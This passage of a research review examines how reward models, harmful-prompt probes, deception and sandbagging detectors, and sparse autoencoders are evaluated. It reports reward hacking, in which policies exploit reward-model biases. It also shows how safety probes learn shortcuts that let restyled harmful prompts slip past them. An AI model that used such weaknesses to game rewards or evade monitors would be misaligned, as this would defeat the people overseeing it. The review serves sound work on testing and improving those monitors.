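Suppose each model's error is the sum of an error common to all the models and an independent error, each with variance 1. A single model then has an error variance of 2, the average of five models has 1.2, and the average of a hundred has 1.01. Averaging more models doesn't reduce the common error, which also has no effect on how much the models disagree.

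Analyzing the scores alone can't reveal an error that every reward model shares. If every model scores long answers 2 points too high, the scores are exactly the same as they would be if long answers really were 2 points better. The researcher needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks whether the answers are correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of K candidate responses makes the problem worse. Afrin and Shihab show that the amount by which the winning response's reward overstates its quality can grow with the square root of log K.

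Different base models can still make the same errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school math problems and used four language models from different developers as judges, one of which was the model being trained. The reward was the average log-probability the judges assigned to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

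Banerjee and colleagues subtract a baseline for each prompt from the reward and divide the result by the variance across an ensemble of twenty reward models, so that the policy learns less from rewards on which the models disagree. With the loosest limit on how far the policy could move, ordinary training of Qwen2.5-7B had a 64% probability of producing a policy worse than the starting one, and dividing by the variance reduced this to 5%. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the probability fell from 38% to 25%. All twenty reward models came from Llama-3.2-1B, and another reward model stood in for the true reward, so these results would not show an error that it shared with the ensemble.

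## Probes and reward models that learn a shortcut

Errors that a whole ensemble shares often come from the training data. If an easily detected feature usually accompanies the label, a classifier can learn that feature as a shortcut. OpenAI's alignment blog gives the example of a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray instead of features of the disease. The shortcut works as long as some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, but it fails at a new hospital.

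### Every difference between two datasets

Teams usually train detectors of malicious prompts on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Any difference between the datasets, including phrasing, length and punctuation, then predicts the label.

Suppose each activation contains a number h for harm and a number s for writing style. Harmful prompts average 0.5 for h and 1.5 for s, harmless ones average −0.5 and −1.5, and both numbers have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The linear classifier with the fewest errors weights each number by the gap between its two averages, so it flags a prompt if

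h + 3s > 0

This classifier is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 84% for one that uses only h. But if someone writes harmful prompts in the style of the harmless dataset, s averages −1.5, the score averages −4, and the classifier catches only 0.6% of them.

Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem, even with no leakage between the splits, because the test prompts come from the same two datasets and so differ in style in the same way.

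### Probes for malicious prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this pattern in real probes. They combined one harmful and one harmless dataset and fitted a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, to the last layer's activations at the last token. On the 20% of prompts they held out, accuracy was above 98% for every model and pair of datasets. They then tested probes on datasets not used in training.

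The table gives each probe's accuracy, in percent, on the largest model in each family. The harmless training prompts for all of these probes came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts that the probe classified as harmful.

| Model | Harmful training data | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
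|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

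The second Gemma probe missed every harmful prompt in HarmBench but flagged 10% of the harmless ones in Dolly. Across the seven models the team tested, 9 of the 14 probes flagged Dolly prompts more often than HarmBench prompts. A badly placed cutoff alone doesn't explain this, because a probe that ranked harmful prompts higher would flag them more often than harmless ones at almost any cutoff.

Word counts did almost as well as activations when the test data came from the same sources as the training data. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how typical each word or short phrase is of the two datasets, was 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%.

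To find out what the probes responded to, Wang's team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. In one table caption, the paper describes this accuracy as high, which contradicts the numbers in the table. GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

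The recovery confirms that phrasing matters, but it doesn't show that the probes can detect harm. The team paraphrased only the cleaned prompts, and a probe that labels every unfamiliar phrasing harmless would get the same scores. The HarmBench results suggest that these probes do roughly that. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would have tested this directly.

The probes also react to single words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better on the cleaned prompts than the support vector machine. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, scored 94% to 98% on data from the same sources.

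When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, each model answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The researchers conclude that the probes failed to use the models' ability to recognize harm. But asking the question changes the activations, so the models may represent harmfulness less clearly when they only read a prompt.

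### Prompt choice in deception probes

Deception probes have the same problem, and testing them on a new topic may not reveal it. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history (AUROC 1.0). But all the lies came from the same role-play template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

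In a common recipe, the two classes differ only in the prompt. The researcher writes the same true statement as the model's response to two prompts, one instructing it to be honest and the other to be deceptive, and trains a probe to tell which instruction the model was given. The probe doesn't use the last five tokens of the statement, so it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

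Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on how much the team varied each choice, and they wrote 57 pairs of instructions but compared only three layers on Gemma. Still, for someone who reports a single deception probe, the pair of instructions is probably the most important choice.

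Natarajan and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive. But these probes could use any trace that the instruction leaves in the activations. One candidate is the response's compliance with the prompt's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and a request to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the format, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. Two probes built with the recipe had AUROCs of 0.170 and 0.069, so they usually rated the wrong answer as more honest.

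Two probes trained on plain true and false statements also scored only 0.070 and 0.105 on this test, so contrasting instructions are not the only cause of the low scores. All but one of the existing probes scored below 0.4. The exception scored 0.956, but its direction was reversed, and it scored 0.000 on another of the team's tests, in which a character privately holds a false belief.

### Whether one deception probe can work everywhere

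Natarajan and colleagues argue that organizations should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. On ten deception datasets, a probe with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best of 16 specialized probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

That last number is too optimistic, because the team picked each probe using the same data they scored it on. To check this, they chose a probe on half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets, each built around one kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. Specialization therefore helps, but a label such as "concealment"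 doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about general probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, where they conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it. They trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the domains, including sycophancy, did well on every one.

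The two results are compatible. Natarajan's team never trained a probe on all ten datasets at once, so 0.721 isn't an upper limit for a general probe. Ying's pooled probe saw examples from every domain it was tested on, so its scores don't show that it would detect an unfamiliar kind of lie.

Ying and colleagues can also predict closely which probes transfer. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, they compute

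w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, while the ordinary cosine between the weights explained 56%. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If probe B works well there, a probe whose outputs closely track B's will naturally work well too. The measure is useful for explaining failures, but it can't warn of them in advance, because computing it requires a probe already trained on the new domain.

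The disagreement is partly about what counts as a lie. In one of Ying's datasets, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as a lie because it violates the user's expectation. Von Klinski and colleagues label an answer by whether it contradicts what the default assistant would say, regardless of the instructions. A detector that was perfect by one definition would give the other team's examples the opposite labels.

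Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe that did much better than earlier ones under their own definition. They added training questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. The probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama-3.3-70B when true and false answers were both placed under a character's prompt. Switching to this test lowered the AUROC of one earlier probe from 0.862 to 0.438 and that of another from 0.901 to 0.328.

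The new probe also scored 1.000 on three tests of specific shortcuts, as expected, because the team designed the training data to remove those shortcuts. The team expects that other shortcuts remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 on answers under a character's prompt, so something else must have caused the low score.

### Generalization as the choice of a subspace

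Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked where the transferable information lies in the training activations. They trained probes on role-playing deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other kinds, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and false reports about insider trading. They kept the first 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them.

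An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on the insider trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers then selected components one at a time, always adding the one that most improved performance on labeled examples of the new kind of deception. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. With about 15 components, the probe reached 0.929 on the reports, and with about 14 it reached 0.832 on sandbagging, nearly as good as probes trained directly on those datasets.

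The role-playing data therefore contained a signal that transfers, but the ordinary fit gave too much weight to other directions. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the original probe didn't help. This is consistent with the example with h and s, where the style direction gets three times the weight of the harm direction because style separates the training data better.

Choosing components this way requires labeled examples of the new deception, which a safety team may not have. Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing them without such labels, using a language model's ratings. The model read the training examples at the two extremes of each component, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to carry over to other settings. A probe on the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the reports and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 78% and 25% of the gap to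 the label-guided selection, respectively. These results are promising but preliminary because they come from one model and one training dataset.

### A code probe that survived a length control

A shortcut can be available to a probe without explaining most of its score. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-4B's activations at the last token of each of 444 programming prompts, before the model had written anything. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the task's tests, with an AUROC of 0.881.

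Prompt length alone predicted the result with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove it, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each entry x_j of the activation as a function of the length ℓ and kept only the remainder:

x_j → x_j − (a_j + b_j·ℓ)

The values a_j and b_j came from the training tasks only. A probe on these remainders scored 0.842, so removing length cost just 0.039.

A linear fit can't remove nonlinear effects of length, so some may remain. But three nonlinear models that used only length scored no higher than 0.657, so length is an unlikely explanation for the score of 0.842. The control doesn't rule out task difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the probe may be detecting hard problems rather than anything about the code the model is going to write.

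### How reward models learn and amplify biases

Reward models learn shortcuts from the comparisons in their training data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favor lists, links, bold text and emojis. A reward model that learns this preference from its labelers is fitting the data correctly. A model can also learn to favor a format because better answers in the training data happen to use it more often.

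A reward model can learn a preference that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examines length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with the preferences of a strong reward model (+0.36). When the researchers exaggerated a feature in one of two answers, preference models chose that answer more than 60% of the time.

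Training a policy makes such biases larger. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, π_ref. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that maximizes it:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Suppose labelers choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest if the longer answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the starting model writes the long version half the time and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^4.05, or about 58. It therefore writes the long version 98% of the time, although labelers preferred it only 60% of the time. Real training usually stops before this optimum but moves in the same direction.

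Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. A reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed. The paper illustrates the case without measuring it, so the size of the original bias is unclear. One plausible source is safety data, in which the preferred response to a dangerous request is often an apologetic refusal.

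### Biases that move when someone removes them

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. An older reward model performed at chance when choosing between the wrong answer and the short correct one, but it usually preferred the wordy correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

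The reward models also penalized doubt. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the reward model's final activations for wordy and for concise correct answers, took the direction p between the two averages, scaled to length 1, and removed it from every activation h before the model computed its score:

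h → h − (p·h)p

This worked for length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. It did not work well for sycophancy or for favoring a particular language model's style, neither of which seems to lie along a single direction.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a penalty on response length. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. When they trained it without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a team that tested only those would have missed the problem.

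Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved, because the optimized policy writes different responses. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to tell which had happened. *BiasReducer* (2026), published after that survey, describes a method for editing reward models and reports average accuracy gains of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points on three bias benchmarks. It also describes training two policies with an edited reward model, which is a more informative test if the researchers measure several biases in the resulting responses.

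### Comparing the remedies

The easiest check is a baseline that uses only surface features. For reward models, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A baseline shows how much of a score surface features could explain, which was nearly all of it for Wang's probes and much less for Di Cicco's. It can't test features that nobody thought to count. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) addresses this by using a program to search for biases, and recommends making such audits a routine part of development.

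Matched pairs keep the two classes as similar as possible, which can improve both the training data and the test. But a classifier can learn any difference that remains. The deception recipe matches the responses word for word and varies only the instruction, so the probe learns to tell the instructions apart.

Editing inputs gives the clearest evidence of what a classifier responds to, if the edits vary content and wording separately. A full test of a malicious-prompt probe would use harmful and harmless content, each in the original phrasing and a new one. Wang's team tested three of these four combinations. The model that writes the edits may also leave a recognizable style or produce odd sentences, like the one about making a bread.

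Holding out whole datasets can expose a shortcut nobody has thought of, as it did for the malicious-prompt probes. But this test doesn't identify the shortcut, and it fails if the held-out dataset has the same one, as in *Rift*, where the topics shared a template. A low score can mean either that the model represents the new cases differently or that the probe missed a signal that was there. Yoo and Skapars could distinguish these explanations only because they had labels for the new data.

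## Scores that random baselines also reach

To build a random baseline, a researcher repeats the analysis with random labels, directions or weights, so that the structure being tested for is missing. If the score is about as high as the original, the original score is no evidence for the structure. A random baseline is more general than one built from word counts or punctuation, which can expose only the shortcuts that the researcher has thought of.

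### Why a linear probe can fit random labels

Suppose a probe has to output +1 or −1 for each of N training examples. If the activations have d entries, this means solving

w·x_i + b = t_i, for i = 1, …, N

where each t_i is +1 or −1. These are N linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If N is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, a solution exists for every choice of labels. General position rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate three such points however someone labels them. It can't separate the four corners of a square if diagonally opposite corners share a label.

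The probe in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* had 852 examples and 3,585 parameters, one weight for each of the 3,584 entries in an example plus a bias. With so few examples, a linear probe can fit any labeling of them perfectly, including a random one, so perfect training accuracy would be no evidence that the activations contain the property. Even with 7,170 examples, twice the number of parameters, a linear probe could fit a random labeling perfectly half the time.

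Held-out data solve this problem. If every label is an independent coin flip, the average accuracy on new examples is 50%, however many weights the probe has. But 50% is often the wrong baseline for held-out accuracy on real labels.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "run" might be tagged as an adjective in both "a run" and "they run". These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

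Suppose a test text has 1,000 words, and 950 of them also occur in the training text. A probe that has memorized every random tag gets those 950 right and correctly guesses about one of the other 50, so the highest possible control accuracy is about 95%. If a probe gets 960 words right with the real tags and 900 with the random ones, the difference, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is 6 percentage points. That is much smaller than the 94-point gap between the probe's 96% accuracy on the real tags and the 2% expected from guessing.

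A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units barely changed its accuracy on the real tags but lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%. Dropout, the most popular way to limit probe complexity at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

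Control tasks could also work for safety probes whose training and test examples share something, such as a question. A researcher could give each question in Sharma and colleagues' data a random label and train a detector to predict that label from the answers. The detector should perform at chance on the test set unless answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets.

### Objections to control tasks

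Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea behind selectivity. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the activation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so the best available probe gives the closest estimate, and weakening a probe on purpose makes the estimate worse. Whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has merely learned the task is, in their view, a false dichotomy.

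A control function c is a baseline that alters the activations instead of the labels. It removes some of the information in an activation, for example everything except the identity of the word. The gain is I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)), where I is mutual information, T is the labels and R is the activations. For part-of-speech tags, the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, gave a higher estimate of mutual information than the control in only five of eleven languages.

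Pimentel and colleagues also prove that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself does, provided that no two words in context share an activation. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it should also apply to a network with random weights. Mutual information therefore can't show what a network has learned. Training can make information easier to extract, which matters for a monitor that has few labels and little compute. Limiting the probe still makes sense for claims about ease of extraction.

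Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, raise a more practical objection. If control accuracy measured only a probe's ability to memorize, it would be the same whichever network the activations came from. They ran the part-of-speech control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. One of their probes was a learned prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag, which the table calls prompting. The numbers are accuracies in percent:

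| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy was lower on the random network for every probe, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. A probe has to recognize a word before it can recall the word's tag, and training evidently makes words easier to recognize. The two baselines support different conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three, which suggests that it mostly memorizes. But on the random network it did hardly better than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns very little by itself.

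Hewitt and Liang had already used this dependence. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer scores higher because word identity is easier to read there. Low selectivity is still a useful warning that memorization could explain a score, but it doesn't prove that memorization does.

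### Random directions

Yen applied the conflict probe, without retraining, to 108 claims in which the model had restored the true year and 62 in which it had copied the altered year. The highest AUROC in the study was 0.98, at the last layer, 28.

Yen then drew 1,000 random directions and used each one to score the same 170 claims. The middle 95% of the AUROCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. For scores unrelated to the labels, the standard error would be

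√((108 + 62 + 1) / (12 · 108 · 62)) ≈ 0.046

and the middle 95% would run only from 0.41 to 0.59.

The band is so wide because most random directions do separate the two groups to some extent. Let μ be the difference between the groups' average activations and Σ the covariance within each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC of a direction w is

Φ( w·μ / √(2 w·Σw) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the two averages are far apart, a random w usually picks up part of the difference, in one direction or the other. By this formula, a band of 0.09 to 0.91 would arise if the averages were about as far apart as a typical claim is from its own group's average. The formula doesn't contain the number of claims, so collecting more claims of the same kind would not narrow the band.

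Two common checks would have missed the problem. The probe's AUROC was stable when Yen regenerated all the claims five times, with a standard deviation of at most 0.025 at the layers reported. A permutation test, which shuffles the claims' labels, gave p = 0.0005, the lowest value possible with 2,000 shuffles. But any fixed direction has a stable AUROC on such data, and many random directions would also pass the permutation test. The test shows that the scores are related to the labels, but not that training the probe contributed to that relationship.

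Yen had also searched 21 layers, which raises the chance that one of them looks good by luck. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 21, the next by 20, and so on. Yen drew 2,000 new directions in each of three ways. Layer 28 remained significant when all directions were equally likely (corrected p = 0.02) and when they followed the spread of the probe's training activations (0.01), but not when they followed the spread of the claims' activations (0.15). No other layer was significant under any of the three.

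None of the three is obviously the right comparison. A probe trained on shuffled labels seems fairer because it goes through the same fitting procedure as the real one. But Yen used only 100 shuffled-label probes in the corrected test, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or 0.21 after correction. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 419 such probes. That would have been practical, since the whole analysis of random probes took about an hour and a half on an ordinary processor.

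Yen decided before running the baselines that the probe had to beat them at half the layers or more to support the claim that most layers carry a transferable signal, and it did not. There is some evidence for a real signal at layer 28, though. At that layer, the probe only weakly separated recalled details from copied ones when the claims involved no conflict (AUROC 0.665), so it isn't just detecting recall. But high scores are easy to get on this data. Probes fitted directly to the claims reached 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer, and 1.00 when the task was only to identify which version of a biography a claim came from.

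### Probes on random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a copy of BERT with random weights. The model's activations were averaged over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative.

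The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own vector. At the embedding layer, let e_v be the random vector for word v and n_v the number of times it occurs in a sentence of n words. Leaving out the vectors that mark each word's position, the probe computes

w·x = (1/n) Σ n_v (w·e_v)

which amounts to giving every word a weight w·e_v and averaging the weights. Fitting can make the weight positive for "superb" and negative for "dull". The knowledge of sentiment comes from the training labels, and the network only has to keep the words distinguishable.

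Méloux and colleagues then compared trained BERT with 20 random copies, using 1,000 sentences. Their p-value is

(1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (20 + 1)

Probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for other properties did beat the random copies. Those on BERT's middle layers were significantly better for parts of speech, and those on the final layers of a small Pythia model were better for the coordinates of places.

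The sentiment result is only weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, so a layer fails the significance test if even one copy matches it. The trained model's advantage over the copies also grew in the later layers, and it might have been significant with more copies.

Whether a random network is the right baseline depends on the claim. A company that only wants to sort reviews can use a probe that relies on which words appear. But if researchers claim that a model has learned a concept of deception, their probe's score doesn't support that claim if a probe on a random network does equally well.

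### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest, and a third used the model's weights from before training.

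To score a latent, researchers have a language model read passages that activate the latent and write an explanation of it. The model then sees passages with some tokens marked and judges, from the explanation alone, whether the marks show where the latent is active. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROCs on this test overlapped between the trained and random versions. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which is consistent with an earlier Anthropic finding that researchers could use such scores to distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

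Heap and colleagues also ran a control that removed more structure. They kept the trained model but gave each occurrence of a token, such as "Tuesday", a new random vector. Scores fell almost to chance. A random network preserves more structure because it starts from the same vector whenever "Tuesday" occurs. An SAE can then learn a latent for that one word, and "the word Tuesday" is an easy explanation to verify.

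The team therefore measured how many different tokens activate each latent. If p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

−Σ p_t ln p_t

The entropy of the tokens a latent responds to is 0 if it responds to a single token and about 2.1 if it responds equally to eight. This entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models and stayed lower in random ones. The SAEs had therefore learned different kinds of latents, but the interpretability score did not reflect the difference. High entropy doesn't prove that a latent represents an abstract concept, since latents in the control with new vectors for every token also had high entropy.

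### Frozen sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. They made three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent gets a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and the offsets.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions, but training can turn them. After each step, the program moves any direction whose cosine with its starting point has fallen below 0.8 back to that limit.
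- In the frozen encoder, the random weights that determine what activates each latent stay fixed. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model predicts which passages activate a latent, given a short description of it. For sparse probing, they pick the latent whose average activation differs most between examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and test how well it classifies new examples. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and tests whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

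The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These are the best baseline results for each score, and they don't all come from the same baseline. The full results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B are more mixed:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
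|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE in causal editing and interpretability, and the frozen decoder comes closest in sparse probing. No baseline comes close on every score. Across two SAE designs and three sets of activations, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, so it is too strong to say that the baselines match it. With only three seeds per SAE, a difference that isn't significant could still be real. On the other hand, one of the baselines that lost had failed to train, with an explained variance of zero.

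Guessing scores 0.50 in sparse probing, and the frozen decoder still achieves 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Suppose a typical random latent separates two classes by 0.2 standard deviations, which makes it about 54% accurate. The best of 73,728 independent latents would separate them by about 0.87 standard deviations and be 67% accurate, because there are so many to choose from.

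The causal editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores there mainly show that the edits hardly worked for any SAE. The results in the table are more informative because the trained SAE scores well above 0.5.

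### What a matching baseline shows

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a score as evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(score | structure) / P(score | no structure)

In a hypothetical example, 90% of SAEs that have found a model's real features score at least 0.87 for interpretability, and so do 85% of SAEs that haven't. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so someone who thought an SAE had a 50% chance of having found real features should raise that only to 51% after learning that it scored at least 0.87.

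A score that random baselines also reach therefore doesn't show that a trained SAE found real features, but it isn't evidence against that claim either. Evidence that the SAE found nothing would have to be a result that is less likely when real features are present. Explained variance doesn't meet that standard, because on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data it was the same for designs that had recovered very different shares of the features. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

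Beating a baseline is also limited evidence, because it rules out only the explanations that the baseline covers. Yen's probe beat two kinds of random directions at layer 28, but Yen hasn't tested whether the signal there reflects the model's next-token prediction rather than a conflict.

### How much the soft-frozen baseline can learn

A baseline estimates P(score | no structure) only if it lacks the structure, which is doubtful for the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues chose it after noticing that an SAE's explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still near their random starting points. They infer that SAEs may reconstruct activations well without finding meaningful directions. They also calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature is close enough for any of the 73,728 directions to reach it.

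That calculation concerns an exact match, but a direction can move a long way toward a feature without reaching it. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37°. If r is the starting direction, training can reach

0.8·r + 0.6·u

for any direction u of length 1 that is perpendicular to r. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random r is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of 0.02. Training can therefore choose u to be nearly the feature itself, which gives the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with it. This is almost 30 times the typical value for a random direction.

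Korznikov's team also tried stricter limits. The table's second column gives the highest cosine a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. All the SAEs started from uniformly random directions, so the last row differs from the frozen decoder above, whose directions followed the spread of the activations.

| Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
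|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
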